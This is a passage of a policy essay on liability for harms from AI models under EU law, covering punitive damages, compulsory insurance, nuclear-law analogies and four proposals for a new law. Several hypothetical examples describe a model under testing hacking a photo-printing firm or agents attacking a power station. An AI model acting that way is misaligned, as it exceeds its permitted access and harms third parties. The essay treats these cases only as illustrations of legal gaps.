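The limits on who can claim, and for what, matter most when the company could afford to compensate all the losses. Suppose an accident causes €20 billion in losses across the EU. If half of this is purely financial loss that national law doesn't compensate, and half of the rest is never claimed because suing would cost too much, the company pays €5 billion. In the €1 trillion example, these limits might make no difference, since the valid claims could still exceed everything the company owns.

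Germany's previous product liability law, which still applies to models released before 9 December 2026, also caps a manufacturer's liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. Victims can recover more only by proving negligence.

The AILD would have changed only the victims' chance of winning. If its disclosure orders and presumption had raised that chance from 50% to 80%, the provider's expected liability in the example would have risen from €50 million to €80 million. Even if victims had been certain to win, expected liability would have been only €100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

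Hacker's 2024 proposals would probably have raised the victims' chance further. His presumption based on Article 55 would have suited disasters better than everyday injuries. Strict liability, which he discussed for some systems, would have removed the need to prove fault. But a company with €100 billion couldn't have paid €1 trillion. The AILD didn't require insurance, and only required the Commission to consider it in a review after five years.

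### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that reveals a larger danger, the court would add punitive damages based on that danger. Weil explains in the magazine Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm, so damages awarded after a disaster come too late to deter it.

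Suppose the model in the invented example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a €10 million accident for the same underlying reason. The company's expected cost from ordinary damages is €1 million. To make it also bear the €1 billion of expected disaster harm, the court would have to add €10 billion in punitive damages, which a company with €100 billion could pay.

The plan fails if small accidents are too rare. If the chance of the €10 million accident were 1 in 100, the punitive award would have to be €100 billion, which is everything the company owns. If the chance were any lower, the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his plan deters only disasters associated with smaller, more likely accidents. A model that caused no smaller accidents before a catastrophe would never trigger an award.

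Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. A company would then gain little by preventing only accidents unrelated to the larger danger. But a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and how much a particular safeguard would have reduced that probability. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the award would differ by the same factor.

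Even American courts would probably reject an award of 1,000 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil knows that the law would have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in American law.

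European law is less compatible with his plan. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment, because German civil law compensates victims and leaves punishment to the state. French courts may enforce foreign punitive damages, but not if they are disproportionate to the harm. Irish courts award exemplary damages only in exceptional cases. The EU's directive on competition damages prohibits overcompensation, and the recitals of the Representative Actions Directive advise against punitive damages. The EU could legislate differently, but a fine that rises with the risk would fit European law better and would avoid awarding €10 billion to a single claimant.

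### Would compulsory insurance help?

Compulsory insurance would be a smaller legal change. EU law already requires it for cars, and Parliament wanted it for high-risk AI in 2020.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In the invented example, if victims were sure to win, a policy covering the full €1 trillion would cost at least €1 billion. Only €100 million of that premium would cover losses the company would otherwise bear. The rest would cover compensation the company could not have paid.

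If the law required the company to buy the insurance policy, the company would have to pay for the whole risk. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would cut the €1 billion premium by €500 million, so the company would be willing to spend €200 million on it.

The premium falls only if the insurer knows about the safeguard. Shavell showed that if insurers can't observe how careful a fully insured company is, the company has no financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance can make accidents more likely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can exclude some companies whose activities would be worthwhile. A small developer might afford the expected harm from its model without owning enough to pay for the worst case.

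In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) is optimistic about insurers because of their role in nuclear power. He expects them to model the risks and help develop safer designs, although he doesn't think they can fully replace regulators.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover without demanding better security. Insurers may even have helped finance criminals by paying their customers' ransoms. To judge a frontier model, an insurer would need to see the provider's test results and have staff who could understand them.

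### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, many insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, published three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), two of them apply to bodily injury and property damage, which are among the harms a company would most want to insure against under the PLD.

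Some insurers wrote broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could leave the defendant without cover. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG and Great American also asked for exclusions.

By 2026 more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, according to CSIS. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but these figures don't show how many have done so. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion, and a Verisk executive told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the company's wording.

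Model providers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a disaster. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks. That is less than a third of 1% of the €100 billion in the hypothetical example. Specialist insurers such as Armilla and AIUC offer customers at most $25 million to $50 million each.

CSIS gives two convincing reasons for the shortage. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurance normally works because few policyholders have an accident in the same year. The paper is less reliable on other details. It says AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability, but its summary lists the frequency of losses as one of the three, while the main text lists the average size of losses instead. Fathom, which sponsored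 the research, promotes the independent safety checks that the paper recommends.

The evidence from Europe is thinner. A 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, included companies in France and Germany, and CSIS reports that over 90% of respondents across six countries wanted cover for AI risks. More than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Two American insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risks. They may be right about chatbots that give customers bad advice, because insurers will soon have plenty of claims to learn from, but there will be no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

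### Nuclear law and state guarantees

Nuclear law combines strict liability with compulsory insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it notes that the sources and likelihood of AI disasters are less clear.

In the United States, each nuclear reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a common fund. According to CSIS, the federal government backs both. Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention, which makes the operator strictly liable and has required cover of at least €700 million since 2022. The operator alone is liable, so victims don't have to find out whether a supplier made the mistake.

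Countries can limit a nuclear operator's liability to the minimum. Copying this for AI would be a bad bargain. In the invented example, strict liability would raise the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but a €700 million cap would cut the provider's expected liability from €50 million to €700,000. The provider would have almost no financial reason to prevent a disaster unless insurers or regulators insisted on it. Germany's version is better for deterrence because it makes nuclear operators guarantee up to €2.5 billion but doesn't limit their liability to that amount.

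The PLD would also be an obstacle, because it forbids member states from capping a company's liability for defective products. The EU would have to amend the directive or pass a separate law for disasters.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies the new law covers. CSIS points out that the American nuclear liability system deals with about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while tens of thousands of companies use AI models. Limiting the law to providers of models with systemic risk would avoid much of this problem, but integrators and deployers would then have less reason to be careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents require. For example, if a criminal uses a model to improve a cyberattack that he could have carried out anyway, insurers and victims would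 disagree about whether AI caused the damage.

A state guarantee can pay victims when insurance runs out. Germany has provided one for terrorism insurance since 2002. For AI, an industry report discussed by CSIS suggests about $500 million in private insurance, then a fund of tens of billions of dollars paid for by the industry, and then government money. The industry fund would do the most for deterrence, because each provider would have to help pay for its competitors' disasters and so would want them to be careful.

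The government's share helps victims, but it adds to deterrence only if companies pay a price for it that reflects their risk. An underpriced guarantee would encourage them to take more risk. It could also count as state aid, which EU law generally prohibits without the Commission's approval.

### Does liability make other industries safer?

Studies of other industries suggest that it can, especially when companies can't use bankruptcy to escape the cost.

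In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas companies to provide a financial guarantee for environmental damage. Before the rule, a small company could go bankrupt and leave the clean-up to the state. Afterwards, some of the smallest companies closed or produced less, and the environmental record of small producers improved. Large producers changed little, as Shavell's theory predicts, because they could already pay for the damage they caused.

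*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) tracks leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. Michigan had used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks, but then made owners rely on private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. The result supports compulsory insurance for risks that insurers can check. An insurer can easily find out a tank's age and material, but not a frontier model's hidden faults.

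The evidence from medicine is mixed. American soldiers, unlike other patients, can't sue over treatment in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to find that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of being sued had apparently led doctors to order treatment that did little good. But Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that after five American states capped some malpractice damages, patient safety in their hospitals got worse compared with hospitals in other states.

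Lawsuits can also hurt a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that several studies found this a stronger deterrent than the damages. But the effect seems to depend on who is harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that when American companies broke environmental laws, they lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so there was little sign of an extra loss from damaged reputation. Customers may be less likely to leave a company that pollutes somebody else's river than one that cheats them. A provider therefore has more to fear for its reputation if its model hurts its own users than if the model helps criminals attack a third party, such as a hospital.

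All of these studies concern accidents common enough for researchers to count. They are good evidence that liability could lead to fewer dangerous answers about medicines, but weak evidence that it could prevent a disaster that might happen once or never.

### Why liability could still reduce the risk

Liability for small accidents can prevent large ones if the same safeguard works against both. A company that isolates its test agents to avoid paying a photo-printing firm €400,000 also makes it harder for the agents to attack a power station. But damages for small accidents justify only cheap safeguards. In the invented example, the company expects to pay €1 million in ordinary damages for the smaller accident, which wouldn't justify a €200 million safeguard, even one that also halved the risk of a €1 trillion disaster.

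Lawsuits can also reveal hidden risks. The parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Ramakrishnan also cites a study which found that private lawyers' investigations have helped to start car recalls. However, he worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating their models, because a record of a known danger helps claimants and can lead to punitive damages.

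This problem should be smaller in Europe. Punitive damages are rare, and under the PLD a company gains nothing by staying ignorant, because neither the claim nor the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what the company knew. The problem remains in negligence claims, where an internal report about a danger may be the claimant's best evidence.

The strongest argument for liability is that companies know more about their models than regulators do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. A regulator must decide which precautions to require, whereas a company that must pay for the harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Harvard College (2026) reports that by February 2026 Weil was proposing to combine strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements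 that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) made a similar case against the EU's approach. They thought the draft AI Act's requirement for error-free training data was unrealistic, and preferred to hold companies responsible for harmful results. Under their proposal, the developer and deployer of a system that companies keep updating, such as a chatbot, would be jointly liable when people manipulate the data. Both would also have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer couldn't pass this duty down the supply chain by contract. A developer could escape liability only by disclosing enough about its data and other inputs.

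These arguments work well for harms that a company can foresee and pay for. For larger harms, Shavell considered direct safety regulation useful because a company must take the required precautions before it starts the activity, whatever its assets. But regulation is limited by how well the regulator knows which precautions to require, and for frontier models the companies hold much of that knowledge.

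## What would a new EU law need in order to reach model providers?

A new law would have to cover models as well as the systems built on them, and make a model's developer liable alongside the companies that use it. To fill the gaps in the PLD, it would also have to let businesses claim, cover purely financial loss and apply before a developer releases a model. Several plans contain some of these elements, but the one that comes closest to including them all is only an outline. Opponents of a new law say the AI Act and the PLD are enough, and that lawmakers should see how the PLD works in practice before adding to it.

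### Four plans

The oldest proposal, *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023), goes furthest. Fernandez wrote it for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted the AILD to make providers of general-purpose AI strictly liable, arguing that courts can't work out case by case how much care such a system needs. Other high-risk AI would have stayed under fault-based liability, but its providers would have had to prove they were not at fault.

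CEPS, a Brussels think tank, published *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) two weeks after the Commission announced the AILD's withdrawal. The paper's plan resembles Hacker's. Victims would have to prove less for riskier AI systems, and companies would be strictly liable for prohibited ones.

Andrea Bertolini's July 2025 study for Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk systems. According to Inside Privacy, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that nobody could have discovered the defect. Its only defences would be force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) and perhaps the victim's own recklessness.

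MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that the study considered the original AILD worse than no legislation, but also criticised its withdrawal because it would probably fragment the law. These criticisms are compatible because the AILD would have given companies a new EU law to learn and still left them with 27 standards of care.

In September 2026, MEPs Kim van Sparrentak (Green), Axel Voss (centre-right), Brando Benifei (Socialist) and Michael McNamara (liberal) asked the Commission for an AI Liability Act. Báo Mới reports that their plan would let people and businesses bring claims against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even for harm that nobody had foreseen. MEPs can't formally propose EU laws, and the four have left important details open.

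| | FLI | CEPS | Bertolini | Four MEPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Model developers, integrators and deployers, jointly | The whole chain, including model developers | Provider or deployer of the system, or both | AI companies |
| Standard | Strict for general-purpose AI | Burden of proof depends on risk; strict for prohibited AI | Strict | Open |
| Harms | Includes non-material and systemic harm | Any AI-related harm | Any physical or virtual harm, including to the AI system itself | Open |
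| Claimants | Injured people; businesses unclear | People and companies | Injured parties | People and businesses |
| Stage | Systems on offer; testing unclear | Testing unclear | Probably only once in high-risk use | Includes training and testing |
| Cap on liability | None | Open | None | Open |

### Which models would the law cover?

Bertolini's plan would rarely reach a model provider directly, because another company usually puts the general-purpose model to a high-risk use. If a cheating detector wrongly failed a student, she could claim compensation from the university or the software company without proving fault. Whichever paid would then have to pursue the model provider.

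The study predicted that such companies would be good at this, since they deal with many users and could combine claims against manufacturers under product liability law. But the PLD doesn't cover a failed exam, so the software company would mostly depend on its contract with the model provider, which may cap what it can recover. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI already bear most of the risk, and that the companies that create it should pay instead. Strict liability for deployers could make this worse for a small business that can't inspect the model it uses.

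CEPS wants liability to reach model developers because much AI-related harm originates in training. But it would tie the burden of proof to the AI Act's risk categories, where general-purpose models have no fixed place. Lawmakers would have to decide where these models belong, as Hacker did by classifying general-purpose AI as high-impact. Otherwise, the medication app's user could sue the American company but would get little help proving their case.

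Fernandez avoided this problem by defining general-purpose AI by the range of tasks it can do or learn to do. Her definition covers AI that a company offers directly to the public and AI that it supplies to other developers. She wanted a minimum threshold but gave only examples, such as Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 is weak by today's standards, so a threshold set at its level would now cover many small developers. If lawmakers wanted to reach only the largest developers, the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk would be a better boundary.

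A law could also apply only to models with a specific dangerous ability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This approach would suit frontier models because their developers already test them for hacking skills. It would not help the medication app's user, and it is unclear from the summary whether victims would have to prove fault.

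Whatever boundary lawmakers choose, they should name models explicitly. The Law Commission of England and Wales is asking whether AI models, as well as AI systems, should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). If EU law stated that models are products, that would end the argument over whether a file of weights is software.

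### What would have to go wrong?

For general-purpose AI, FLI's plan would drop the PLD's requirement of a defect. The medication app's user would then need to prove only that the model's answer had harmed her. Fernandez argues that providers expose people to a risk that those people don't impose in return, and that this risk remains even when a provider takes the right amount of care.

The law would still need some limit on liability. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants and it correctly puts the best-qualified one first, the others miss out on the job because of its output, but nobody has wronged them. Requiring the output to be wrong or unlawful would exclude this case.

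Liability for criminal misuse is harder to design. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in his emails, strict liability without a further condition could make the model provider pay his victims. Lawmakers could limit liability to cases where the model gave the criminal something he couldn't easily have found elsewhere, but victims would then face many of the problems of proof that strict liability was meant to remove.

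### Which victims would gain?

The table shows whether four people or companies from earlier examples could make the model provider pay.

| | FLI | CEPS | Bertolini | Four MEPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication app's user, who can't prove a defect | Yes | Perhaps, with easier proof | Not directly | Probably |
| Customer whose home insurance a chatbot cancelled | Perhaps | Yes, with easier proof | No | Probably |
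| Photo-printing firm that a model in testing hacked | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Start-up that paid its users and faces a liability cap | Uncertain | Only if the law also bans caps | No | Unknown |

The law would need careful drafting on purely financial loss. Suppose an accounting assistant makes the same tax mistake for a million small businesses and costs each of them €1,000. The provider would owe €1 billion, which is more than four years' revenue from those customers if each pays €240 a year. Many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss partly to avoid liability on this scale. A sensible compromise would keep fault-based liability for such losses but require the provider to prove it was not at fault, and impose strict liability for injuries, damaged property and break-ins.

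Non-material harm also matters for chatbots, because the PLD would not help someone who was humiliated by a fake image but did not become ill. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) cite an estimate that xAI's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. They propose "conversational liability" for AI that imitates a human relationship, using techniques such as remembering personal details and avoiding disagreement. They go too far in claiming that nobody is legally responsible for what AI systems say, since German courts have already held companies responsible for false statements by their AI.

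The MEPs' plan is the only one of the four expressly aimed at training and testing. The photo firm would benefit most from a simple rule that a developer must pay for damage its model does outside the developer's own systems during a test, whether or not anyone was careless. Lawmakers could also require large developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before testing dangerous models, so that the firm would have someone in Europe to sue. That duty might be hard to enforce against a company that sells nothing in Europe.

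FLI's plan would close a gap for victims of open models, which the PLD exempts if nobody supplies them commercially. Fernandez objected to this exemption because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. She would have allowed at most a narrow exemption for academic researchers who kept their models secure and didn't pass them on. A university that published a model for anyone to use would then face unlimited strict liability, which it might not be able to insure against. Many universities would probably stop publishing models, so a cap on liability for non-commercial developers would be better.

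### Contracts, evidence and insurance

The start-up in the fourth row needs a rule about contracts between companies. CEPS wants to stop powerful developers from forcing customers to waive their right of recourse. A ban on such waivers wouldn't be enough, because a company that can recover only €20,000 of €630,000 hasn't formally waived that right. Fernandez wanted to ban contractual limits on a provider's liability, but she justified the ban as consumer protection, so it might protect only victims.

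She also suggested dividing responsibility between companies according to what each knew about potential harm, with model cards as evidence. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. If the American company's card stated that the model missed dangerous drug combinations, it would prove both that the company knew about the problem and that it had warned the start-up. A rule that counted the knowledge but not the warning would penalize developers for disclosing their models' limits.

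Fernandez also suggests that the AI Office or a similar authority could act as a single contact point for evidence and give claimants an initial view of whether a company had met its duties. This would help claimants whatever the standard of liability. The AI Office can already demand a model's technical documentation, so victims would no longer have to start without evidence. Fernandez proposed this for high-risk systems, but it would be at least as useful for general-purpose models.

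FLI's summary and the CEPS article both leave out compulsory insurance, so neither plan deals with disasters that cost more than a company owns.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Opponents argue that nobody has shown the existing law to be inadequate. In January 2025 the German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn said many stakeholders had told her the current regime covered every known case, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wanted lawmakers to study the full impact of the PLD first. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, reports that the Czech government pointed out that no court cases had shown a need for new rules.

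This is a good reason not to rewrite the rules on injuries yet. The PLD's presumptions may work well against model providers, and judges have not had a chance to apply them. It's a weaker reason to wait on harms that the PLD excludes, because experience with the PLD won't give a hacked company a claim under it. The lack of judgments could mean that AI rarely harms anyone in ways the law can't handle, or that victims don't sue because they can't prove their case.

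A second argument is that Europe should rely on prevention. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, Jahangir reports. She has a point about the largest disasters, since no payment could make up for them. Benifei replied in an interview that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims, according to Soares. Preventing harm and compensating victims are separate problems, and the photo firm would want both addressed.

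Industry and its allies also worry about cost. A provider that had to pay for every wrong answer would raise its prices, and it might withdraw from medicine or refuse small customers whose use it couldn't check. Złotowski said new legislation would hurt business, and the Spanish right-wing MEP Jorge Martín Frías blamed Europe's weakness in innovation on its habit of regulating. Nannini cites figures that put private AI investment in 2023 at about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe. That gap is poor evidence against liability, because American companies face class actions and punitive damages that European ones mostly don't.

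Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, answers that liability rules require no changes to how companies design AI. He concedes that companies would probably need insurance, but cites a European Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU are already insured. That figure is less reassuring for AI, because many insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies.

Supporters say that the present law is expensive too. Nannini argues that 27 sets of national rules burden European start-ups more than large American companies, which can afford lawyers in every country. CEPS makes the same argument and cites a 2020 estimate that new AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy, once wider benefits such as fewer accidents are included. That study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose models. The argument about fragmentation is sound,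 but it supports only a law that replaces national rules, which the AILD would not have done.

The most practical objection to a broad new law is that it would overlap with existing claims. The medication app's user could sue the American company under the PLD, under the new law and for negligence. Each claim would have its own conditions and defences, and arguing all of them would add to legal costs. A law limited to losses outside the PLD would avoid most of this duplication, but it would be less useful to her because she would still have to prove that the model was defective.

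### The debate in October 2026

When the Commission announced the AILD's withdrawal in 2025, it said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach, according to Euronews. Two months later, Voss and Benifei asked it to include an updated directive in its next digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Their main grievance, according to Nannini, was that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would cover them. The resulting changes to the AI Act did not revive the directive. In December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

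MEPs returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger exploded, everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. Stanciuc reports that she wants the new act to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on another planet.

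Members of the same political group also disagree. Voss, who belongs to the same group as Kokalari, called in the debate for an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Hahn and McNamara are both liberals. Their group, Renew Europe, held a seminar on 10 November on who is responsible when chatbots harm children, and says the seminar exposed gaps in EU law.

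Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the AILD's failure, citing "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement, according to Soares. In 2024 France said the directive might do more harm than good, and Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, according to Nannini. Italy and Denmark objected too. These six countries have about 37% of the EU's population, and four or more governments representing over 35% can normally block a law of this kind.

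They were objecting to a particular text, however. Court-ordered disclosure caused the most discussion, partly because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit. Strict liability would make much of that disclosure unnecessary, as Bertolini's study points out, but it would also interfere more with national law. A short law on damage that models cause during testing might be easier to agree on, since it would leave most national rules unchanged and address incidents governments have already seen.

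MEPs have also asked the Commission to revive the directive, in written question E-10-2026-003743. By early December, the Commission had apparently neither published an answer nor proposed a new law.
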